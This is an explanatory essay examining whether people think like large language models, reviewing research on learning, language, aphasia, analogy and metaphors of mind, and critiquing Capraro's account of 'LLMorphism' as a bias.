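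The Brown researchers used the order of examples to test whether neural networks learn like people. People learn a task that follows a simple rule better when related examples are grouped together, but they learn a task without a simple rule better when the examples are mixed. Networks learning from the prompt also did better with grouped examples on a rule-based task, while networks learning by changing their weights did better with mixed examples on a task without such a rule. This pattern is unlikely to be simple imitation of people, because it appeared even in networks trained on artificial tasks rather than on human writing. It is stronger evidence of a shared principle than fluent conversation is, although quite different systems could share that principle.

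Researchers have also tested whether models can learn languages that people can't. Noam Chomsky and others have argued that LLMs reveal nothing about human language because they would learn an impossible language as readily as a real one. An impossible language breaks rules that all human languages seem to follow. For example, it might mark a verb as singular or plural exactly four words after the verb, whereas the rules of real languages depend on phrases rather than word counts.

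In 2024 Julie Kallini and colleagues trained small GPT-2 models on several altered versions of English, including shuffled ones, partly reversed ones and one with the four-word rule. The models learned ordinary English more easily, contrary to what Chomsky's claim would suggest. Tim Hunter objected that the study had not compared the four-word rule with an equally complex rule based on phrases, which is the contrast linguists care about. Xiulin Yang and colleagues then tested twelve languages and found that GPT-2 could distinguish real languages from impossible ones fairly well, but not perfectly. When Imry Ziv and colleagues tried more languages and alterations in 2025, GPT-2 learned most real languages and their impossible counterparts equally easily.

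The results so far come from small models and depend on which languages and alterations researchers choose. Researchers can't ethically raise children on an impossible language, so the human evidence comes partly from adults. In 2003, Mariacristina Musso and colleagues taught German speakers real and invented rules of Italian and Japanese. The participants could learn both, but activity in part of Broca's area rose with practice only for the real rules. A model's ability to learn both kinds of rule therefore doesn't establish that it differs from people. Researchers would also need to show how it learns them.

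People and language models differ more clearly in how much data they learn from. By one common estimate, a child has heard fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. Llama 3.1, the model Centaur is built on, was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which is over 100,000 times as much. Evolution may well give children a head start, as a believer in LLMorphism could reply, but then people have something important that LLMs have to make up for with text.

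### Language and thought

In *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2024), Kyle Mahowald and colleagues distinguish two kinds of language skill. Formal linguistic competence is knowing the rules and patterns of a language, such as that "the keys to the cabinet" takes "are". Functional linguistic competence is using language to do things in the world, which also requires reasoning, factual knowledge, keeping track of a situation and understanding other people. They judged that LLMs had become very good at formal competence in English but were still uneven at functional competence.

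They based the distinction partly on people with aphasia, a loss of language usually caused by a stroke or other brain injury. Some people with severe aphasia can still reason, do arithmetic and work out what someone else believes. In 2005 Rosemary Varley and colleagues described three men who could not reliably tell from a sentence such as "the lion killed the man" who had killed whom. Yet they could tell 59 − 13 from 13 − 59 and work through sums with brackets. Order matters in both tasks, so the men had trouble using order in sentences but not in arithmetic. Brain scans of healthy people are consistent with this, since the areas that respond strongly to language respond little to arithmetic or logic puzzles.

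This is strong evidence against the idea that all human thought is a kind of text generation. If it were, a stroke that destroyed someone's ability to make or follow sentences should destroy the rest of their thinking too. But these men had language for decades before they lost it, so their cases don't show that people could learn arithmetic without words. They also don't show how healthy people produce sentences, so someone could still hold that *talking* works much as it does in an LLM.

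LLMs may still separate language from reasoning to some degree. Mahowald and colleagues thought future systems might need separate parts for the two, which developers could build in or training could produce. The two paths that Claude uses for addition suggest that training can at least produce specialised procedures. The case against equating all thought with language rests on evidence from people, so it would hold whatever researchers find inside LLMs.

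### When the models do better than people

It has recently become harder to show that LLMs don't think as people do by pointing to their mistakes. Live Science's article on Centaur mentions a February 2026 study in which researchers blamed the architecture of LLMs for "reasoning failures" that leave them incapable of in-depth thinking. That claim is hard to reconcile with what models had already done in mathematics. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. AI has since solved open problems in research mathematics.

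Weak overall performance can no longer support the claim that LLMs differ from people, though particular errors still can if they reveal that LLMs use a different method. Solving mathematics problems that very few people could solve does not make LLMs more like people, and training for correct answers seems to move models away from human behaviour.

Arguments that people differ from language models now have to rest on mechanism, learning, the body and what is at stake for each. The evidence on mechanism is mixed. Readers and transformers find earlier words in somewhat similar ways, but they clearly differ in how much they retain. Language models learn from vastly more data than people do, though the Brown results suggest that some principles of learning may be common to both.

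The effects of having a body and something at stake are harder to test. Someone playing the two-step task may be hungry, bored or keen to earn a bonus, and any of these might change how carefully they think about the route. In Centaur's input, the treasure is only a word in a transcript. To show that this difference matters, a critic would need evidence that hunger or the prospect of a reward changes the process people use to choose, not only which alien they pick. Psych-101 is of limited use here because it excludes experiments that Binz and colleagues could not put into words.

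## Can someone think people work like language models without being biased?

When Capraro calls LLMorphism a biased belief, he could mean that it is false, because people do not work like LLMs, or that people hold it for a bad reason, because they infer it from fluent output. A belief can have either of these faults without the other.

In 1862 the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, used the Earth's loss of heat to calculate that the planet was between 20 million and 400 million years old. It is about 4.5 billion years old. His reasoning was careful, but he wrongly assumed that heat moves through the Earth's interior only by conduction. Someone who had chosen 4.5 billion out of superstition would have been right, but for a bad reason.

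*Deflating Deflationism* defines a cognitive bias as any systematic deviation from norms of rationality in human judgement. By that definition, Kelvin's wrong answer does not make him biased, and someone who habitually trusts lucky numbers is biased even when they get the right answer. The evidence from aphasia counts heavily against the strongest version of LLMorphism, that all thought is text generation. But direct comparisons of people and LLMs have given mixed results on the weaker versions, so critics can't show that everyone who sees a likeness is biased just by saying they are wrong, and have to examine their reasons.

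### Researchers who defend the likeness

In *Shared Minds*, Tremblay, Marois and colleagues (2026) reviewed 363 articles and concluded that people and AI systems work through comparable mechanisms. They argue that both rely on statistics, association and approximation rather than perfect logic. Both also show biases, distort what they remember and make decisions that are hard to explain.

Tremblay and colleagues think that critics who call an LLM a stochastic parrot are comparing it with an idealised person who reasons by deep symbolic understanding. They cite, among others, the psychologists Nick Chater and Mike Oaksford, who argue that the mind copes with uncertainty mainly by weighing probabilities. They accept that people and AI differ in embodiment, intentionality and conscious experience.

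Their argument draws on decades of research into how people reason and remember, not on output alone. Its weakness is that the shared mechanisms are so broad. A computer that forecasts the weather also processes statistics and approximates, yet nobody concludes that it thinks like a person. The review also treats cognition as acquiring, encoding and retrieving information, which makes some likeness almost inevitable. The researchers' stated goal was to support the case that human and artificial cognition are "very much alike", and a narrative review gave them a lot of freedom in choosing which studies to emphasise.

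If people and LLMs make the same errors, that could make the case for their similarity more specific. *Deflating Deflationism* gives the example of the question "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" Many people answer "two" without noticing that it was Noah's ark, and early or smaller LLMs often did the same. People who study a list such as "bed, rest, tired, dream" often remember seeing "sleep", which was not on it. Some of LLMs' false statements may likewise come from association.

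The match between human and LLM mistakes is imperfect. In an old riddle, a car crash kills a father and injures his son, and the surgeon says, "I can't operate – that boy is my son!" The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. LLMs kept giving that answer even in a version where the mother had died in the crash, a mistake people may be less likely to make. *Deflating Deflationism* offers these parallels only as suggestive evidence that an LLM's mistakes don't prove it can't reason, because people make similar mistakes and can reason. For the same reason, the parallels don't show that people merely match patterns.

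The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander argues in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026) that people who dismiss AI as a next-token predictor are confusing levels of explanation. Evolution selected brains for survival and reproduction, and equipped them to learn from experience. Alexander thinks the brain's most powerful learning method is predictive coding, also called predictive processing. It gives a person a model of the world, which might include the fact that tigers pounce. In his comparison with LLMs, AI companies correspond to evolution and next-token prediction corresponds to predictive coding.

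On this view, a child learns addition partly by predicting what the teacher will say after "three plus three is". But an adult doing a sum just does the sum, without thinking about predicting the next sound or about reproduction. Alexander thinks the same is true of an LLM, which also learns by predicting but does arithmetic when it works out a sum.

He also compares the internal workings of models and brains. To break a line of text in the right place, Claude has to keep track of the number of characters so far and compare it with the line's expected length. Anthropic's researchers found that Claude represents these numbers as positions along coiled curves in six dimensions, and compares them by rotating the curves. The closest human equivalent Alexander could find was in cells that help people keep track of where they are. The joint activity of these cells has the mathematical shape of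 a doughnut.

This argument doesn't depend on chatbots sounding human, but its step from similar training to similar thinking is doubtful. Predictive coding is an influential theory, but how much of human learning it explains is disputed. Even if it explains most of it, similar goals can produce very different systems. Evolution selected oak trees and people by the same standard, and they have little in common. The coils and the doughnut show that LLMs and brains are both strange inside, but not that they are alike. Alexander himself expects their algorithms to differ, perhaps in important ways. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten accepted the likeness only in a "very limited sense", because prediction leaves out why someone wants to speak and how they judge a sentence before saying it.

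Barenholtz makes the bolder claim that human language "is also an LLM" and exists alongside an "animal" intelligence that feels. But *How Do I Know What to Say Next?* (Bishop and Cowley, 2026) quotes his qualification that the brain is not an LLM, though it may exploit the same structure by generating words from the predictive structure of the words before them.

Barenholtz illustrates that structure by imagining that archaeologists dig up clay tablets in an unknown script, and someone finds an algorithm that correctly predicts the right side of each tablet from the left. Nobody can read the tablets, but the algorithm shows that the script itself has enough structure to predict one part of a text from another. He thinks LLMs have revealed the same thing about our language. An LLM has never seen red, yet it can use the word well because it has learned where "red" falls in relation to "blood",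 "firetruck" and "stop". He would find it extremely surprising that words alone contain enough structure to generate more words if people produced language in some other way, such as by applying rules of grammar or connecting words to things.

This part of his case does rest on output, and the structure is less surprising than he suggests. A program can learn to predict the height of the tide from past heights, even though the tide is caused by the Moon and Sun rather than by past heights. Anything regular leaves a record that a good enough program can learn to continue, and people who chose their words by grammar and by looking at the world would leave such a record too. Bishop and Cowley are sympathetic to Barenholtz, but they locate the structure in the accumulated record of what people have said and written. They don't think this structure can explain what someone does when speaking to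 somebody, even when saying "boo to a goose".

Barenholtz's other evidence is uneven. He mentions Zipf's law, which says that the second most common word in a text tends to appear about half as often as the most common one, the third about a third as often, and so on. But the psychologist George Miller showed in 1957 that hitting typewriter keys at random, with the space bar dividing the "words", gives much the same pattern, so Zipf's law is weak evidence about how people produce language. Barenholtz also points out that LLMs show a left-to-right advantage, but that might reflect the order in which people wrote the text.

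Barenholtz's evidence from people is more useful. People build up and understand sentences piece by piece, and words that are hard to predict take them more effort. Other theories can explain these findings too, and next-word probability greatly underestimates the trouble readers have with sentences they at first misread. MPCR Lab's summary of his lecture also cites the limits of human short-term memory. These fit his case poorly because LLMs don't share them, as *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* points out. Barenholtz includes limits on attention and memory in his account of how people choose the next word, but then part of his explanation doesn't come from the LLM.

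When a reader asked what the human equivalent of a token was, Barenholtz replied that he didn't know. He has also said he is trying to devise experiments to test his theory more directly, and that he discusses it in public in case others have ideas for or against it. He may well be wrong about human language, and he gives too much weight to the success of LLMs. But he is proposing a theory and looking for evidence, which is different from talking to a chatbot and deciding that people must work the same way.

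### Defending LLMs without likening people to them

Some arguments that seem to support LLMorphism are really about machines. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, criticise what the computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls "Justaism", the habit of dismissing LLMs as "just" something simple. To the claim that an LLM is just a next-token predictor, they reply that by the same reasoning people are "just next-child producers", since evolution favours whatever leaves more descendants. They reject this description of people and use it to show that a simple goal can produce a complicated system.

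They also explain how predicting text could lead to something more than prediction. People write with aims, such as persuading or informing, so an LLM that learned to represent a writer's aims would predict the writing better. Hussain and colleagues go on to ask whether, if simple predictive goals are too simple for thought, people might lack genuine thought too, since some leading theories also describe the brain as a predictor. The argument looks like this:

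1. A system that learns by a simple predictive goal cannot think.
2. People's brains learn by a simple predictive goal.
3. Therefore, people cannot think.

Most readers will find the conclusion absurd and reject one of the premises. Hussain and colleagues want them to reconsider the first. Someone inclined to LLMorphism could instead accept both premises and the conclusion, or a milder version, such as that human thought is less than it seems. So an argument meant to raise people's opinion of LLMs can lower the opinion of human beings held by readers who are surer that prediction is mindless than that people have minds.

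Hussain and colleagues set aside the question of whether LLM cognition is human-like. They note that evidence of human-like cognition in an LLM would also be evidence of cognition in general. The reverse doesn't follow, because a system might think nothing like we do.

*Deflating Deflationism* also defends LLMs against arguments that explain away their apparent minds. One such argument is that an LLM isn't really reasoning because it only predicts tokens. But to complete "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is", a system has to get the logic right, whether by reasoning or by some shortcut. So prediction and reasoning are not always rival explanations. Similarly, explaining someone's behaviour by their neurons doesn't have to conflict with explaining it by what they wanted. A critic who thinks a low-level explanation rules out a mind in an LLM has to explain why such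 an explanation doesn't rule out a mind in a person.

The paper supports only the modest conclusion that LLMs may have beliefs and desires in an undemanding sense. On one such account, a belief is an internal state that represents something as true and plays the right part in causing behaviour. We say that a dog believes there is a cat up the tree without assuming that the dog's belief works exactly like ours. If an LLM has beliefs in this sense, people, dogs and LLMs have something in common, but we can infer very little from this about how a person thinks.

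### The reply from Capraro and his co-authors

Capraro and Walter Quattrociocchi wrote *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence* (*Nature*, 2026) with Gary Marcus, and *Epistemological fault lines between human and artificial intelligence* (2025) with Matjaž Perc. In *LLMorphism*, Capraro cites both papers to support the claim that similar language does not entail similar cognitive processes.

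That claim is true, but it doesn't refute the defenders of similarity. Hussain and colleagues and *Deflating Deflationism* never say that LLMs work as people do. Tremblay and colleagues and Alexander see a likeness but don't infer it from language alone. The claim weakens Barenholtz's argument from the success of LLMs, but not his evidence from human reading. Whether LLMs have general intelligence matters little here, because a machine could match people at every task and still work differently.

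To show that the defenders are wrong, Capraro needs evidence that people and LLMs differ in the relevant way. He points out that human language comes from living bodies with needs, emotions, social obligations and something to lose, while LLMs learn statistical regularities in text. These differences are real, but they may not change how a person puts a sentence together. *Deflating Deflationism* raises a similar problem for people who say that consciousness requires a body. Cognitive scientists disagree about that, so anyone who relies on it has to argue for it. Barenholtz could accept nearly everything on Capraro's list and assign it to the "animal" intelligence that exists alongside language.

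### Is LLMorphism a straw man?

On Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, a user called thepasch complained that Capraro defines the belief as biased from the start and then spends the paper attacking a straw man. The user added that the paper never defines "LLM-like" or "human-like".

It is fine to define a bias as a kind of error, as we do with the gambler's fallacy. Someone who has just seen a fair coin land heads five times in a row thinks tails is now more likely, and we can call this a fallacy because we know the chance of tails is still one half. Nobody knows nearly as much about how people produce sentences, so Capraro can't identify the bias just by hearing what someone believes. Another commenter asked whether we know that people *don't* work like LLMs. We don't, at least for the weaker versions of the claim, but that is no reason to believe they do.

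Capraro's best reply is that he never objected to every comparison. He accepts that people, like LLMs, predict, compress information, generalise, imitate and recombine what they have learned, and he does not count predictive processing as LLMorphism. He says that the comparison becomes biased when people:

- inflate partial similarities into a general account of human cognition;
- treat similar language as sufficient evidence of similar cognitive architecture;
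- extend mechanisms specific to LLMs to people while ignoring things like the body, emotion, upbringing and thought without words.

The second condition answers most of the complaint because it describes an inference that is bad whether or not people turn out to resemble LLMs. Attributing that inference to Barenholtz or Alexander would be a straw man, but Capraro doesn't discuss either of them. He is concerned with a mistake that ordinary people might make, and surveys and experiments could test whether they do.

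The other conditions are harder to apply. To say that someone "inflates" the similarities is to assume that they are only partial, which a believer disputes. And someone who has thought about the body and concluded that it makes little difference to how people form sentences isn't ignoring it. They may be mistaken, but Capraro would need evidence to show that, and his paper compares people with LLMs in only a few sentences. He also leaves out the strongest defenders of similarity, which makes it easy to think that their view rests only on a bad inference.

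The complaint about "LLM-like" is mostly right. Capraro does suggest some beliefs that might make up LLMorphism, including that speech is next-token prediction, that people learn mainly by extracting statistical regularities, and that human reasoning aims at plausible output rather than truth. But only the first is distinctively about language models. For example, the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argued in 2011 that reasoning evolved largely for arguing with other people. A reader persuaded by them might well agree that reasoning often aims at plausibility without ever having heard of an LLM.

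A better definition would state which process people and LLMs are supposed to share and how much of the mind it covers. For example, someone might claim that people choose each word according to probabilities that depend mainly on the previous words. Evidence could show that this claim is false, so it is more useful than the claim that people are "like LLMs".

### How to tell a considered view from the bias

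One way to find out why someone believes that people work like LLMs is to ask whether they would still believe it if LLMs worked differently. For example, if researchers discovered that chatbots draft whole paragraphs at once and then polish them, instead of writing word by word, would the person still think that people talk by predicting the next word?

Suppose chatbots turned out to draft whole paragraphs. Someone who had relied on experiments with readers might be a little less confident, since they would have lost an example of a machine that talks the way they think people do, but the experiments would still support most of their case. Someone who had reasoned only from the fluency of chatbots would have no support left. They might even start saying that people draft whole paragraphs too, which would show that they had based their view of people entirely on their view of machines.

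It also helps to ask exactly what is supposed to be alike, what finding would count against the likeness, and whether the conclusion goes further than the evidence. University of Oxford's *Like humans, ChatGPT favours examples and ‘memories’* describes a comparison that does well on all three. Researchers looked at how LLMs handle made-up words such as "friquish" and "cormasive", and found that the models, like people, rely on analogies with words they have met before. But they also found that the LLMs generalised from every occurrence of a word in their training text, whereas people have a mental dictionary in which each word counts once, however common it is.

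Suppose ten rare words form their nouns with "-ity" and appear once each, while one similar word takes "-ness" and appears a thousand times. "-ity" is ten times as common if you count each word once, but "-ness" is a hundred times as common if you count every occurrence. People and LLMs could therefore both work by analogy and still give different answers, and a researcher could test which count each of them follows. Someone who concluded from this study that people and LLMs both form new words by analogy would be making a considered comparison, but to conclude that people are LLMs, they would have to ignore the part of the result where the two differ.

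Critics of LLMorphism should be able to pass the same test. In *The Mimicry Trap*, Gilestro describes a habit of admitting that an unfamiliar creature or machine has done something intelligent, then discounting the evidence as imitation or surface patterning. A critic who treats every likeness between people and LLMs this way makes their own view impossible to disprove. The Brown researchers' finding about the order of examples should count as some evidence of a likeness, because it is hard to dismiss as imitation.

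The test works better on arguments than on people. Someone may get the idea from a chatbot, later read the research that supports it, and forget which came first. Many others will have no argument of their own because they heard the idea from an expert. Someone who takes Geoffrey Hinton's word that people understand language much as LLMs do may know nothing about reading times or brain scans. But trusting a pioneer of neural networks on a question about neural networks is an ordinary and often sensible way to form a belief, and it isn't the reversed inference. Other experts do disagree with Hinton on this question.

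## Why might chatbots bring this idea to ordinary people's minds?

Hinton and Barenholtz reached their views through research, but most people who use chatbots will never read a paper about reading times or brain scans. Capraro suggests two ways the comparison might still occur to them. One is analogical transfer, in which people carry features of a familiar thing over to another that seems to share its structure. The other is metaphorical availability, which is how easily people can find words for describing thought in their culture's current vocabulary, here that of LLMs. He thinks the two reinforce each other. Both ideas come from work in psychology and linguistics, most of it done before LLMs existed. That work makes his suggestion plausible, but it doesn't show how many people have come to see themselves this way.

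### From the machine to the mind by analogy

In *Structure-Mapping* (1983), the psychologist Dedre Gentner argued that an analogy carries over the relationships between things but mostly not their individual qualities. A battery is like a reservoir because each stores energy and releases it to power something else. Whether both are cylindrical or similar in size doesn't affect the analogy.

In an analogy, Gentner calls the thing that supplies the knowledge the base and the thing being explained the target. When a teacher says that an atom is like the solar system, the solar system is the base. Students should conclude that electrons revolve around the nucleus, but not that the nucleus is yellow. Some relationships shouldn't carry over either. The sun is both hotter and more massive than the planets, but only the difference in mass carries over, because it is connected to attraction and distance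 in a system that explains the orbits. Gentner calls this preference for connected systems over isolated facts systematicity, and it tends to favour causes and effects.

She had some evidence for the emphasis on relationships. In one set of studies, people wrote down what they thought comparisons such as "A cigarette is like a time bomb" meant. They wrote mainly about relationships, and the comparisons they rated most apt were the ones where they had written most about relationships.

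An LLM offers just such a connected system. It learns from text, and what it has learned determines how it responds to a prompt. Someone can put a person in the LLM's place and keep the structure, as these two lines in a simplified version of Gentner's notation show:

CAUSE [LEARN FROM (LLM, training data), RESPOND TO (LLM, prompt)]

CAUSE [LEARN FROM (person, experience), RESPOND TO (person, question)]

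The second line is true, since people's answers obviously depend on what has happened to them. The analogy becomes LLMorphic when someone also infers that people produce their answers by predicting one word after another. In the LLM, this prediction is in the middle of the causal chain, so by Gentner's principle people are likely to carry it over with the rest of the analogy.

| LLM | Person | Where the match breaks |
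|---|---|---|
| Training data | Experience | Much of experience never gets put into words, and people go on learning from it all the time |
| Prompt | Question | An LLM produces nothing until it gets some input, while people speak up unasked |
| Generation | Speech | People often want something from a listener before they have found any words |
| Context window, the text an LLM can take into account at once | Short-term memory | An LLM keeps a separate record of every token in the window, while people soon forget the exact wording |

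The differences in the table weaken this analogy because they affect how the parts work together. The fact that brains aren't made of silicon doesn't weaken it, just as a battery's shape doesn't weaken the comparison with a reservoir. But some of the differences in the table are less clear-cut than they look. Claude picked a rhyme before it wrote the line leading up to it, so an LLM can also have an endpoint before it has the words to reach it.

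Gentner separated how people form an analogy from whether they should believe it. Her rules depend only on structure, so they can produce a neat set of false conclusions. For example, physicists gave up the picture of electrons circling like little planets about a century ago, but it is easy to grasp and many people still imagine atoms that way.

### Why compare people with LLMs, and not the other way round?

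An analogy between people and LLMs could run in either direction. In *Features of Similarity*, Tversky (1977) showed that people have clear preferences about the direction of a comparison. He asked 69 Israeli students to choose between two phrases, and 66 preferred "North Korea is similar to Red China" to "Red China is similar to North Korea". For all 21 pairs of countries, most students preferred the phrase that compared the less prominent country to the more prominent one. Other students rated how similar the countries in each pair were, and their ratings were higher on average when the more prominent country came second.

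Tversky explained this with a formula in which shared features add to similarity and unshared ones reduce it:

similarity of *a* to *b* = θ(shared features) − α(features only *a* has) − β(features only *b* has)

Each set of features counts for more when its features are prominent. People focus on the thing they are asked about, *a*, so α is larger than β.

Tversky's evidence came from comparisons of things such as countries, shapes and letters, so applying his account to LLMs is a conjecture. Suppose that for some user the features people and LLMs share count for 10, the features only people have count for 8, and the features only LLMs have count for 3. With θ = 1, α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, the similarity of an LLM to a person is 10 − 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 8 = 6, while the similarity of a person to an LLM is 10 − 0.8 × 8 − 0.2 × 3 = 3. This user could find a chatbot quite like a person without finding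 people much like chatbots.

Tversky's account poses a problem for Capraro's argument. Humans are more prominent than LLMs in most people's lives, so on this account the anthropomorphic comparison, "LLMs are like people", should come more naturally than "people are like LLMs".

Which of two things is more prominent depends on the topic. Tversky notes that we say "Turks fight like tigers" and not the reverse, because tigers are famous for fighting. LLMs are now famous for producing language by predicting the next word, so when people discuss how sentences get made, an LLM may be the obvious thing to compare a person with, even if it is less prominent in every other respect.

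The order of a comparison also changes its meaning. In Tversky's example, "a man is like a tree" implies that people have roots, while "a tree is like a man" implies that trees have a life history. Similarly, someone who says that an LLM is like a person probably means that the LLM understands things, but someone who says that a person is like an LLM may well mean that the person lacks understanding.

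The base of an analogy also has to seem better understood than the target. Few people could explain a transformer, but many have heard that an LLM predicts the next word. That description is short and causal, and it sounds like an explanation. People have no comparable account of their own thinking, and someone asked how they arrived at the sentence they just said will probably have no idea. The description of LLMs leaves out nearly everything that happens inside the network, but people can still apply it to human thinking as long as it seems like an explanation.

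When people have no such explanation of a machine, they may instead explain it by comparing it to a person. In *What Are We Thinking About When We Are Thinking About Computers?*, Sherry Turkle of MIT describes children who opened up electronic toys and found a chip, a battery and some wires. They could not see from these parts how the toy worked, as they could from a bicycle's pedals and gears, so they asked whether it knew things, had feelings or cheated. Robert, aged seven, saw a friend beat a noughts-and-crosses game called Merlin, and called it a "cheating machine" when he tried the same trick and only drew. The makers had programmed Merlin to make a mistake only occasionally.

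A user who doesn't know how chatbots work may explain them in human terms, while someone who has heard that chatbots predict the next word may explain people's thinking the same way. This could help explain how one technology might encourage both errors, though nobody has shown that it does.

### Older machines, older metaphors

In *Metaphors We Live By* (1980), the linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson argued that people understand abstract things largely in terms of more concrete ones. We talk about spending, saving and wasting time as if it were money. We also speak of the mind as a machine when we say we are a little rusty or running out of steam, and as a brittle object when we say somebody cracked. These two metaphors lead to different expectations, because a machine that breaks down simply stops, while a brittle object that shatters may send pieces flying.

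People have long compared the mind to their technology. In *Metaphors of Memory*, Draaisma (2000) follows comparisons for memory from the wax seal and the book to the phonograph, the photographic plate, the computer and the hologram. In 1925, Sigmund Freud compared the mind to a children's writing pad with a clear sheet over a layer of wax. Lifting the sheet erased the writing but left a trace in the wax. Freud thought the mind likewise took in new perceptions with one system and stored lasting traces in another. He accepted that the pad, unlike memory, could not bring back what had vanished. He wrote that psychologists had to keep changing their comparisons because "none of them can serve us for any length of time".

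Researchers have compared memory to a hologram. Each part of a holographic plate holds information about the whole image, which seemed to fit evidence that memories are spread across the brain. But according to a review of his book in Leonardo, Draaisma found that papers using the comparison attracted fewer and fewer citations over some 30 years, and he judged the likeness slight and often misleading. The comparison between human minds and LLMs could also lose favor.

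Gentner and Grudin (1983), in *Ninety Years of Mental Metaphors*, traced how psychologists' metaphors for the mind changed. They collected 265 metaphors from the first issue of *Psychological Review* in about one year out of every ten between 1894 and 1975. Early authors described ideas as struggling with one another like animals. Comparisons with mathematical, physical or artificial systems were rare at first, with only five in the issues up to 1915, but had become the most common kind by the last three decades. The sample is small, and psychologists' writing may not reflect how other people talked about the mind.

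Gigerenzer and Goldstein, in *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*, think that familiarity with a new machine has a lot to do with whether it catches on as a picture of the mind. Simon, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, learned to program an IBM computer in the summer of 1954, and before the summer was over he had begun to think of both people and computers as manipulators of symbols. Most psychologists were slow to adopt this idea. At Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies in the mid-1960s, the computer ran for 83 hours in an average week, of which 56 went on debugging and maintenance. Gigerenzer and Goldstein argue that the idea won wide acceptance only after personal computers reached psychologists' laboratories in the late 1970s.

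The timing fits, but cheap computers also made such theories much easier to build and test, so familiarity may not be the only cause. Simon pointed out that people got this idea from computers only if they were already wondering how humans process information. He also denied that it was a metaphor, since he regarded his programs as theories to test like any others. Still, if daily use of computers helped persuade trained psychologists, daily use of chatbots might have the same effect on ordinary people.

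Ideas have passed from people to computers and back before. The French engineer Gaspard de Prony organised human workers into a system for doing calculations, which inspired Charles Babbage to design a mechanical one. Simon later modelled people on computers. People may now model themselves on LLMs, which learned from human writing.

Turkle found that computers also changed how people outside psychology talked about themselves. The magazine Psychotherapy Networker reports that she heard people at MIT use terms such as "programming" and "clearing buffer" to describe what happened in the human mind. She called computers "objects to think with", meaning that people used them to work out ideas about life, mind and the self. One student she interviewed, Doug, played four characters in online games, each in its own window. He spoke of turning parts of his mind on and off as he moved between windows,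 and described real life as "just one more window". Turkle argued that windows had become a metaphor for a self with many parts.

A machine can also lead people to stress the human qualities it lacks. Turkle (2007) recalls in *Authenticity in the age of digital companions* that the first children to grow up with electronic toys described computers as rational machines and people as emotional machines. The children thought emotion made people special, but they still counted people as machines.

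### What conversation adds

Chatbots may bring this idea to mind because their replies read like something a friend might have written. People can notice that resemblance on their own, whereas they need someone to explain how a mind is like a clock or a hologram. According to Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, people often miss a useful analogy even when they have the relevant case in memory. Studies suggested that what comes to mind tends to share surface features with the thing in front of them, although researchers later disputed this.

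Noticing one similarity between chatbots and people may also lead someone to look for others. Gentner and Markman (1997), in *Structure Mapping in Analogy and Similarity*, proposed that people judge ordinary similarity much as they interpret analogies, by matching the parts of one thing with the parts of another. Someone who sees that a chatbot's apology resembles their own, a closer similarity than they would find with a clock, might go on to match what produced the two apologies.

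People could talk to ELIZA in the 1960s, but it soon ran out of sensible replies. An LLM can work alongside a person and do much of what they do with words. Someone stuck on a wedding speech can ask a chatbot for one, then compare it line by line with their own attempt. They can also ask the chatbot whether people think the way it does, and get a fluent answer.

Having a body might strengthen the effect. Friedman (2025), in *Artefacts of Change*, argues that robots that look and act like people may change how we relate to ourselves, because we respond to them much as we do to humans. Friedman's argument is philosophical, and such robots are still fairly crude. A text chatbot has no face, but its words may more directly prompt people to compare how it thinks with how they think.

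### Joking about your context window

Capraro lists "prompting", "hallucination", "training data" and "pattern completion" among the terms that could become everyday descriptions of human thought.

It would be hard to count how many people use chatbot terms to describe human thinking, because many of these words were applied to people first. People were said to hallucinate, pay attention and train long before computers were, and actors had prompters. A man who says his brother "hallucinated" a conversation may be using the new sense of the word, a confident falsehood, or he may be exaggerating in the old way. "My context window is full" is a clearer borrowing, since hardly anyone outside computing used the phrase "context window" before LLMs.

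People can describe themselves in terms borrowed from machines without believing they work like those machines, as when they say they have run out of steam. One online commenter on Capraro's paper joked about a husband whose wife keeps accusing him of having an LLM's personality, which is a complaint about him rather than a belief about how people think. Another commenter described something closer to LLMorphism. After learning about LLMs' chains of thought and their short- and long-term context, they had begun to reason about the brain as if those concepts described how it works. They wondered whether this was like the Tetris effect, in which people who play the game for hours keep seeing falling blocks afterwards. This is a useful illustration, but one comment can't show that the habit is common.

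One way to tell a joke from a belief is to see whether the speaker draws conclusions from it. Someone who says after a long meeting that their context window is full usually means that they are tired. If they also decide that trying to remember how the meeting began is pointless, because it must have dropped out of the window, they are reasoning as if their own memory worked like an LLM's.

### Does wording change what people believe?

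If words carry beliefs, changing the words in a text should change what readers think. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this for beliefs about AI in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*. They prepared seven or eight pages of articles about either LLMs or recommendation systems, the software that suggests what to watch or buy, and wrote each set in two versions. Where one version said that nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do", the other said that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them".

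The final sample was 815 US adults, who answered questions before and after reading. The questions covered who is to blame when AI causes harm, whether people will lose control of it, whether it will replace doctors and teachers, how well safety testing works and whether AI is good for society. Hou and colleagues compared the versions using Bayes factors, which can support the absence of an effect as well as its presence. With both technologies combined, the evidence favoured no difference between the versions on 12 of the 13 measures and was inconclusive on the other. For LLMs alone, there was weak evidence of an effect on one measure, about how teachers will compare with AI, but with 13 measures this could easily be chance.

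Another 97 participants read articles warning of catastrophic risks from AI, and afterwards had a clearly worse view of its effect on society. They also became less confident in safety testing, though this result is less certain because the questions about it were different the second time. The researchers conclude that a text's content may matter more than whether it describes AI in human terms.

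This result slightly weakens the case for metaphorical availability. Hearing a few LLM words may do little unless somebody also argues that people work like LLMs. But the experiment described machines in human terms, the reverse of LLMorphism, and its questions were only about AI. It also lasted only one session. Hou and colleagues allow that repeated exposure could have an effect, and years of repetition made "running out of steam" ordinary English.

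### Who might resist the comparison?

Capraro expects several things to weaken the idea's appeal, though he has not tested any of them. The most direct is thinking about how people and language models differ. An analogy depends on which features people compare, so someone who thinks only about fluent answers will find a close match. The match looks worse when they are reminded that a friend remembers last summer because she was there.

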